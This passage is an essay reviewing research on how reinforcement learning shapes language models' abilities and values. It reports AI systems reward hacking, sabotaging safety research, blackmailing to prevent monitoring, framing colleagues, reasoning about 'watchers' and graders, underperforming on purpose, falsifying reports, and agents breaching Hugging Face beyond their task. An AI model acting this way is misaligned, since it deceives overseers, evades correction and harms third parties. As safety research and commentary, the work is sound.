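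Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforced version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

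An extreme example shows how a reinforced model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with many. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the reinforced model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the reinforced model solves 60% of problems and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the reinforced model still solves 60%, but the base model solves 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Reinforcement made the model reliable on most problems but removed the variety in its attempts that sometimes solved the others.

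A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the reinforced model to 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the reinforced model for four of six. The samples are small, but the base model's successes don't look like guesses.

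Later studies found much the same. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after reinforcement. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for facts. Reinforced models recalled more facts in a few attempts, but the base models had nearly caught up by 256 attempts. Reinforcement seemed to make facts the models already stored easier to recall, and it taught few new ones.

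The most thorough test is from October 2026. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reinforced models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from, and divided each gain into three parts:

- finishing an answer before running out of tokens
- getting the answer right more often when finishing
- solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems where the reverse happened

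The third part, newly solved problems, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the reinforced model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up after further sampling and reading. Most of the change came from finishing on time when the token limit was tight, and from being right more often when it was more generous. Under Yang's strict definition, a problem counts as new only if the starting model finished all eight attempts, so a model that learned to complete a long argument it used to abandon would get no credit for this in the third part.

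### Problems the base model never solves

In the best-known result on the other side, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on many kinds of reasoning puzzle. They report in their ProRL paper that the model went from never solving some tasks to solving them every time. They conclude that reinforcement learning can discover new solutions if it runs long enough on unfamiliar tasks.

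Byrnes is open to this but doesn't think the paper proves it. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the puzzle is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never succeeds. If reinforcement raises its success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though the base model could already do every step some of the time.

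By Byrnes's own measure, though, that change amounts to about 65 bits, far more than the 10 in his first example. One improvement, such as checking each step before moving on, counts 20 times because solving the puzzle requires it 20 times. Byrnes replies that a random model's chance at such a long task would be much lower too, so pretraining would still get most of the credit. He is probably right, but the example shows that a small change in behaviour can have a very large effect on a long task.

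Yang's comparison included a later version of the ProRL model. On physics problems, with answers limited to the length its developers had trained it for, the model's entire gain came from finishing within the limit. But most of its training did not cover physics, and Liu and colleagues made their claim mainly about new kinds of puzzle.

Agents are a harder test because they have to use the result of one step to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first had to find out who the director was. The reinforced model solved 81 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts each, and the base model solved 77. The reinforced model solved five that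 the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. On mathematics, which the training hadn't covered, it gained three and lost three, so a difference of a few questions could easily be chance. Zhai and colleagues also found that the training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

Imitation seems to be a more reliable way to add new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at any number of attempts. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points in five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they added a little imitation to each round of training, using a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the model could do, the share rose by 9.8 points over the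 base models. They also chose the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems more carefully, so imitation may not account for the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning alone can improve a pretrained model's reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. Earlier gains had come mostly from formatting answers correctly, but this one reflected better reasoning.

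The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models are probably much larger and have had much more reinforcement learning. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, so its answer was not in any existing text. Byrnes points out that mathematicians could follow the argument with concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and go by playing itself, surpassed centuries of human knowledge in a few days. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the base model could have found the same argument in a million attempts.

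### Knowing which step to take

If reinforcement adds few new steps, it may be teaching the model when to use the ones it has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid of two models. They sorted the sentences in reinforced models' reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the base model take that kind of step.

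The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reinforced model's internal activity determined which kind of step to encourage. The reinforced model therefore controlled the timing of steps that the base model wrote. Across four pairs of models, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning, although the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. On school-level mathematics, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reinforced model 97.2%.

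The same method recovered only about 11% of the gain for models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation adds new steps, while reinforcement teaches a model when to use steps it already has. They acknowledge that their method might be worse at capturing what imitation adds. The activity patterns also came from training the base model to match the reinforced model's choices, so they may contain some of what reinforcement taught.

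Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler hybrid. They let a base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, and took the reinforced model's next token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. The base model alone got 10.0% right, the hybrid 18.4% and the reinforced model 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the reinforced model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

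The 4% figure does not measure how much reinforcement changed the model. Each borrowed token changes what the base model writes next, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Choosing which tokens to replace also required running the reinforced model at every step.

Making a base model more decisive does not reproduce the whole effect of reinforcement learning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces a procedure that favours answers the base model already rates as likely, and it nearly matched reinforcement learning on several tests without any training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the procedure added 2 to 4 points on an easier mathematics test but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, the reinforcement-trained model's choices often differed from the base model's most likely ones.

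These findings fit the human comparison better than they first seem to. In the juice story, reward made the baby more likely to turn round when that would help, but didn't teach it how to turn round. Learning when to check a result could likewise count as a small shard. However, the baby also came to want juice, and none of these experiments tested whether the models came to want anything new.

Byrnes also cites the reasoning that models write before answering as evidence that reinforcement has a small effect. Reward usually depends only on the final answer, so nothing in reinforcement keeps the reasoning readable. If reinforcement had transformed the model, he would expect the text to drift towards gibberish, but so far it is mostly still recognisable language. This is decent evidence against a total transformation but weak evidence about smaller changes, since a mathematician's notes can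 stay in plain English even when the way they think about a problem changes completely.

### How much computing goes into reinforcement

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, so reinforcement learning would have been 1% or less of a run that size. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) also described spending on it as small compared with pretraining.

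The share of computing used for reinforcement learning has probably grown a lot since then. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, was doing mostly reinforcement work. In July 2026, Byrnes used 20% as a guess for the share and thought it might be over half. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI warns that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The share of computing is therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning changes a model.

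Some critics ask why companies would spend so much on reinforcement learning if it adds little. Byrnes answers that the change is small compared with everything a model learns, but it is the change customers pay for. A company could get it more cheaply by training its model to imitate one that already reasons well, but the company with the strongest model has no better model to imitate.

Pretraining also has diminishing returns. By one rough estimate, ten times as much pretraining removes only about 11% of the prediction error that training can still remove. A company that has already pretrained on trillions of tokens may therefore gain more by spending the next dollar on reinforcement learning, even if the first trillion tokens did far more for the model. If reinforcement learning gets 20% of the computing, that roughly indicates where extra spending helps, but it doesn't show that reinforcement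 learning produced 20% of the model's abilities.

### What ten bits can choose

Two days after Byrnes published his argument, Millidge published an explanation of why reinforcement learning works so well with so little information. It can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten updates, which pretraining never does. Millidge argues that pretraining gives a model many bits of information about everything, including which of two synonyms an author happened to choose. Reward gives only a few bits, but they can matter more because they are all about whether the model did what the developers wanted.

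As evidence, Millidge points out that ordinary prediction training on a model's own successful answers gives a signal at every token and still works less well than reinforcement. This isn't decisive, because Song and colleagues got good results from a weighted version of such training, though with a tiny model. Millidge agrees with much of the argument from information. He thinks reinforcement can move a model only a short way, in a very precise direction, and that this is why developers first use midtraining to bring the model close to the target.

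One critic of Byrnes's argument noted that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up information in a model but has no bearing on its safety, while the model's goals and dispositions might take up very little information and matter enormously. Byrnes agreed that facts like the bakery's pastry are irrelevant but thought pretraining supplies goals too. For example, a base model that reads "I'm cold" may continue the text with someone putting on a coat, and once it has tools, the same expectation could lead it to act.

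Byrnes's ten bits are enough selection to pick the kindest person out of a thousand, or just as easily the cruellest. In the invented numbers for insecure code, the malicious character's rise from 0.5% to 57% took less than seven bits by Byrnes's measure. Pretraining supplied that character and most of the bits, but it would be misleading to conclude that it determined the model's values.

Reward is scarce in human lives as well. By Ord's estimates, a model gets about one bit of reward for every 120,000 bits from text if its answers are 10,000 tokens long and a fifth of computing is spent on reinforcement learning. The estimate for people was one bit for every 2,700 bits of reduced experience, or one for every 420,000 if only success at whole tasks counts. These numbers are all very rough, but anyone who thinks that scarce reward rules out the comparison with models would have to explain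 why it doesn't also rule out an effect of reward on people.

A clearer difference is that people also learn from other things before the reward arrives. Patel gives the example of someone who starts a second company. She learned very little from the mere fact that her first company succeeded or failed. She learned mostly from customers, mistakes and conversations along the way, through prediction as well as reward. In the reinforcement stage, a language model usually learns only from the score. It may read error messages or search results while it works, but the standard method doesn't train it to predict them.

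Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes the effects of reinforcement learning deep and narrow. For example, a DeepMind program was superhuman at go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If that holds for language models, reinforcement learning might improve their mathematics and code without much effect on how they treat people. Yet the insecure code experiments, which used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, changed models' behaviour in conversations unrelated to code. Almost all studies of what reinforcement learning adds have counted solved problems, and a model can solve the same problem whether its goal is to help the user or to get a high score.

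## What reward does to values learned from text

Researchers can test whether reward changes what a model is trying to do by training it on tasks where cheating earns reward, then checking how it behaves in other settings. The results matter most to people who compare only the reward stages of training with human learning, because their comparison depends on reward affecting a model roughly as it affects a person.

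### The thought that earned the reward

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. A system that learns from reward doesn't automatically come to want reward, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, as when the baby came to want juice.

If the same holds for language models, the effect of a reward depends on why the model did the thing that earned it. Suppose two pupils copy a classmate's homework, and the teacher, who sees only the homework, gives both top marks. One pupil believes the teacher lets the class work together, and the other believes copying is cheating. Both will probably copy again, but the first has learned that working with friends is rewarded, while the second has learned that breaking rules is. The second lesson is more likely to cause trouble in an exam or a job.

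The policy gradient has the same property. Imagine a model that plays an honest character with probability 0.99 and a rule-breaker with probability 0.01. It has to write a program that passes some tests, and the prompt forbids a trick that would fool them. The honest character uses the trick one time in a thousand, and the rule-breaker uses it half the time. If the model uses the trick, the probability that it was playing the rule-breaker is

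(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The gradient raises the rule-breaker's score by the difference between this and the old probability, 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82. So each reward for the trick makes the rule-breaker more likely, perhaps even in conversations unrelated to programming. Now suppose the prompt allows the trick and both characters use it half the time. Using the trick is then no longer evidence of which character is acting, just as when users asked for insecure code, so the gradient for the rule-breaker's score is zero. The reward still makes the trick more common, but mostly because the honest character uses it more.

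This is the persona selection model with reward added, and the numbers are invented. If the persona selection model is roughly right, rewarding a language model for a bad act can do a lot of harm or hardly any, depending on how the language model interpreted what it was doing.

### Byrnes's account of dilution

Byrnes expects reinforcement on checkable tasks to make models worse more generally. In *Foom & Doom 2* he divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts when circumstances change, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Each stage of training changes the proportions.

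Pretraining supplies much more lasting niceness than treacherous niceness, because people who are nice in internet text don't usually turn out to be callous backstabbers. It also supplies a lot of behavior that is neither. Preference-based reinforcement removes most of that behavior, because the judges can see it and mark it down. But treacherous niceness looks just like lasting niceness until there is an opportunity for betrayal, so the judges reward both and the ratio between them stays the same. Byrnes thinks this describes the chatbots of 2024, which is why he finds it reasonable that people thought Claude was nice. Reinforcement on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, so the treacherous share grows at the expense of the rest.

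As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in each round of training, developers keep only the attempts that pass a check, then train the model to produce each kind of attempt as often as it appears among those they kept. Honest attempts pass 50% of the time. Attempts that use any available means pass 80% of the time, because they can cheat when honest work fails.

| | Lasting niceness | Treacherous niceness | Remainder |
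|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| After preference-based reinforcement | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| After 5 rounds on checkable tasks | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| After 10 rounds on checkable tasks | 15% | 85% | 0% |

If cheating gave no advantage, the treacherous share would stay at 5% however long the training ran. Byrnes describes developers giving up some niceness for each gain in competence. He expects better-designed tasks to reduce this loss, since early ones had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, but he doesn't know whether it can fall to zero. More resources and power would help an AI pursue almost any goal, so a tendency to grab them might be an advantage even when the task has no obvious bug.

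In February 2026 Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that companies had partly worked out how to limit the damage from a "little sprinkling" of reinforcement learning. By July he was comparing how older and newer models misbehave. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023 and had apparently had no reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks its craziness was recognisably human, whereas recent models misbehave by pursuing a goal ruthlessly. If a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning already does this, he expects more of it to be worse. A critic replied that nobody can say how quickly reinforcement learning makes models less nice, and Byrnes agreed that he couldn't work out a limit from first principles.

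Both accounts predict trouble when training rewards cheating. They disagree about what happens to two models that cheat equally often and earn the same rewards but understand the cheating differently. Both models should get worse if training selects only for success, but perhaps only one will if training strengthens the thinking behind the cheating.

### Cheating that spreads, and cheating that doesn't

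Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it can lead to other misconduct. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When the prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly didn't engage in the other misconduct.

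Outsiders can't train Claude or use Anthropic's tasks, so other groups have tried to repeat the result with open models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, which took only 24 updates.

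The researchers combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. One measured whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a monitoring system that could detect the model's misbehaviour. Another measured whether it would invent a legal violation by a colleague so that the firm would expand the model's own role. The other eight came from staged conversations with an AI auditor. Scores rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

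Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with a few extra words in the prompt. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with this prompt also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

This is good evidence that the model's interpretation of an act matters as well as the reward. The tasks, the reward and the cheating were much the same in both conditions, so selection for success can't by itself explain why only one group got worse. Byrnes accepts that prompts like this can reduce the damage, but he still expects damage overall. The prompt might also hide some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misconduct that appears only when triggered, so a model might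 behave well in ordinary tests and badly in a setting that resembles its training.

The UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They described the cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them, yet all four learned to cheat under most settings. One 32-billion-parameter Olmo model then framed a colleague in 27% of trials, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, barely changed. A smaller Olmo model that had learned about the cheats from documents instead of the prompt framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Permission to cheat in the prompt also made no measurable difference,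 though most tests produced little misconduct for it to prevent.

One accidental finding fits Turner's argument quite well. In some runs, the researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from its original version. Those models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, the models reasoned openly about the cheat and showed more misconduct elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the models that didn't mention the cheat had mostly memorised a trick. If so, reward strengthened something much narrower in those models than a decision to cheat.

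In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. The models found many, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated more on some new tasks. But on six tests from the Anthropic study, they showed almost no more misconduct than before the training. The researchers think reinforcement had taught the models a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, by contrast, did make both models broadly misaligned.

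The researchers also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the model during training that reward hacking was the mark of a broken and unsafe AI. The model cheated anyway, but its other behavior didn't change. In the toy calculation, breaking an explicit rule should have strengthened the rule-breaker. A possible explanation is that the model had stopped paying attention to the rule, since its reasoning never mentioned it, and so may not have treated cheating as breaking a rule.

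Published results probably make the spread look more common than it is. One researcher says that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published. Even the cheating can be hard to produce. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. As with "parka", reward can't strengthen an act until the model tries it, so Byrnes's selection process has few chances to reinforce cheating in a model that rarely thinks of it.

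### Telling the model beforehand that cheating is fine

If the meaning of the act matters, developers might be able to change that meaning before reinforcement starts. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained the model on these documents and then on the same rigged programming problems, but left the permission out of the prompt.

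The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Every training run with the documents scored worse (0.37 to 0.55) than every run without them (0.25 to 0.36).

Jose and Stastny think pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that their documents may have strengthened the link by giving the model more to read about cheating. To test this, they trained a model on new documents that made a link it didn't already have, describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often. The original model showed no such change when it learned to cheat. So the documents could link a new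 trait to cheating, but they couldn't remove the existing links.

Someone who grew up believing that borrowing money is shameful might likewise read a persuasive book about sensible debt, agree with all of it, and still feel like a failure after taking out a loan. The model trained on 200 million tokens of persuasion, but on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The researchers tested only one model and one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that more documents, or more specific ones, might have worked.

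These results make it harder to study reinforcement separately from pretraining. The same reward made the model more inclined to judge by consequences or more inclined to blackmail, depending on what the text had connected with cheating. Turner's argument still applies here, but the text determines much of what reward can reinforce.

### Conduct during o3's reinforcement

The experiments with rigged tests are small and artificial. For a large model, the best evidence comes from versions of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI saved during training. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of part of o3's reinforcement learning on capability tasks, which came before any safety training.

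The model o3 reasoned more and more about how someone might be grading or watching it, a habit the researchers call metagaming. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning didn't explain the broader increase in metagaming, because in at least one test metagaming grew while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also started to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it.

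Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, this reasoning increased after the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop its developers from deploying it. It didn't increase in the same way when the researchers changed the story so that a *low* score would stop deployment.

The model's conduct didn't steadily get worse, however. The rate of misaligned actions rose in some tests and stayed high in others. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its desire for power, the rate fluctuated and ended close to where it began. The researchers found no sign of the malicious characters that appear in emergent misalignment. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of training, so the model can't have learned to think about graders mainly by being rewarded for cheating.

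This is only partial support for Byrnes. Reinforcement did make the model attend more to what would count as success, but it didn't reliably make the model act worse. The test of his account is also incomplete, because he describes reinforcement on checkable tasks wearing away niceness that preference training had already selected, and this version of o3 hadn't yet had its safety training. What that later training did varied a great deal:

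| Test | Measure | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety logs | Reasoning about grading | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | Reasoning about grading | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Safety training appears to have been very successful on the first test, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the grader or just stopped writing about it. On the second test, the released model did worse on both measures. On a third test, which gave the model an impossible programming task, reasoning about grading fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. If a model behaves well because it expects someone to check, safety training may have taught it what the checkers like.

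### Acting for the grader

Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that a model acts on what it thinks the grader wants. To test this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, worked with versions of o3 from the same kind of training. They trained one copy of each version on documents saying that the grader rewards a particular style of code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another style. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

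grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

Suppose the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second uses it 20% of the time. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the model mostly follows the grader. The gap would be about zero if neither the grader nor the leadership influenced the model, and negative if the model followed the leadership. Comparing two copies is useful because a single copy might use a style simply from having read a lot about it.

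The gap grew as reinforcement went on, whether the documents set the grader against the leadership or against the user. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the job without it. An early version of the model behaved about the same whether the documents said the grader valued honesty or finishing the job. A late version's honesty depended heavily on which of these it had read. The same thing happened when the model faced a penalty unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

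Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target leaves room for a model to learn to want reward, because he argued that wanting it isn't automatic. A baby that gets sugar only from juice pouches may end up wanting juice. If it got sugar from pouches, apples, honey and cake, it might come to want sweetness, the only thing they have in common. Similarly, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and working out what the checker rewards helps with nearly all of them, so reinforcement has many chances to strengthen that habit. The model has also read about how its own reward works.

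Some models learned to cheat without wider misconduct. Højmark and colleagues found that learning to cheat raised GPT-OSS-120B's grader gap from 33 to 86 points on one measure of coding style. Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less. So a model can become much more attentive to the grader without starting to express a wish to harm anyone. Byrnes needs to explain why such a model learned to pursue success without becoming callous. He might reply that a model that is honest only when honesty scores well is already close to callous.

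Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, so their method does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that needs it for something else. Another limit is that beliefs learned from synthetic documents can be shallow, as Jose and Stastny showed, though a shallow belief would be more likely to hide an effect here than to create one that grows with reinforcement.

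### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

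Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to make a cheat seem legitimate. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

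Of all the evidence so far, this looks most like Byrnes's "success by any means". The agents attacked Hugging Face for a test score, and nobody had asked them to. Yet they didn't behave like the callous individual Byrnes describes, who treats everyone else as a resource. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

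An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't sacrifice it for the group. Such a sacrifice may show a kind of loyalty the agents learned from human text, which would fit the persona account. But some agents already believed that the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose. An agent could also have been trying to help other agents get high scores, which isn't a particularly kind aim.

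Wijk and colleagues inferred the motives mostly from what the agents wrote in their reasoning. With about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely on AI to read much of it, and one AI summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Their investigation didn't cover the cause of the behaviour, and they couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had withdrawn it. To find out whether reinforcement produced the behaviour, someone would have to test versions of that model from different points in its training in the same situation, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

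## Whether a system that imitates people inherits their values

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to predict human writing long before they worked to earn a score. Some researchers see that writing as the best reason to expect decent behaviour from AI. They argue that people have lived alongside one another for a very long time without wiping themselves out, so a good enough copy of people probably wouldn't wipe them out either. This argument doesn't need a theory of how values form, and it could hold even if pretraining is nothing like childhood or any other part of a human life.

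### The argument from a good copy

The fullest version comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Michael Cohen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. They made a draft public by April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. They argue from three premises that an advanced system trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction:

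- No human being has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few people who did gain it would let everyone die.
- An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody could tell apart from a person's. If it took over the world and then let humanity die out, both acts would clearly set it apart from a person. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who expects such a disaster has to explain in detail how the training would fail.

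Nobody has ever ruled everyone unopposed, so history gives little evidence about what people would do in that position. Some would surely become tyrants. Defenders of the argument reply that many imitating systems would exist at once, so no single one is likely to gain that much power suddenly, and that even a tyrant would want people alive to rule. This is a fair reply about extinction, which is all the paper covers, but it doesn't rule out a lot of other harm.

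The premise that an advanced learner will imitate well may also fail in rare situations, because the training loss is an average. Suppose a model copies people perfectly except in one situation in a million, where it gives the person's actual choice a probability of 0.01 instead of 1. Its loss in that situation is about 4.6, but this adds only 0.0000046 to the average, roughly two millionths of the usual loss of a model that predicts text well. Training would correct the error if the situation kept coming up in human text, but a real opportunity to seize the world has never come up there.

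Such a precise failure would still need a cause, and most of the paper deals with causes that other writers have proposed.

### Planners, stories and demons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in 2008 that predicting people well requires decisions about what to pay attention to. The part of the system that makes those decisions, the planner, has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would first have to discover that its choices affect the world. During training, its choices affect only one computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. The planner may know a lot about people, since it has to predict them, but it never sees its choices affect them. The simplest belief that fits its experience is that its choices affect only the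 computation.

This reply works well for pretraining but less well for agents, which run commands and read the results, so they constantly get feedback on how their choices change things outside them.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a plan has no effect unless something carries it out. An imitator might work out how someone would order computer parts and use that to predict the person's next email. If developers let it send emails, it should send roughly the ones the person would have sent.

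The best-known proposal adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A hidden planner with its own goal might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursue its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper took its examples from reinforcement learning. They argue that in an imitator, the planner would only have to approve whatever the imitating part produces during training, which takes no ability to plan. Training would then gradually repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful. They don't consider this conclusive, partly because the planner and the imitating part might share parameters.

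Pope and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, and Byrnes answered it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He pointed out that a person can hide a desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. He suspects that the brain edits desires much more crudely than gradient-based training does. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire. If Byrnes is right about the brain, this difference between brains and language models is good news.

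The other proposals don't depend on a hidden planner. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". A learner might adopt the simpler rule and do the job by whatever means worked best, including taking over the world to make sure of success. But even a person who spends hours on a sentence behaves very differently from someone who would take over the world to get it right, and a learner that has to account for all its data should pick up the difference.

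Paul Christiano proposes that if a predictor evaluates every possible explanation of its data, one explanation might be that intelligent beings are broadcasting the data and plan to insert a harmful mistake at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that a theory explaining the same data without such beings is simpler.

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that mistakes its own past output for the opening of a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. The people it imitates don't know how to conquer the world, so its continuation would describe a conquest without containing a plan that works. Neither Branwen nor Christiano claimed his scenario was likely.

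The reply to Branwen is reassuring about the risk of conquest by AI, but less reassuring about crimes that any novelist could describe accurately. Claude's attempts at blackmail in Anthropic's tests required no superhuman plan, and Kutasov and colleagues favored the explanation that the model had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story.

### Whether a predictor is an imitator

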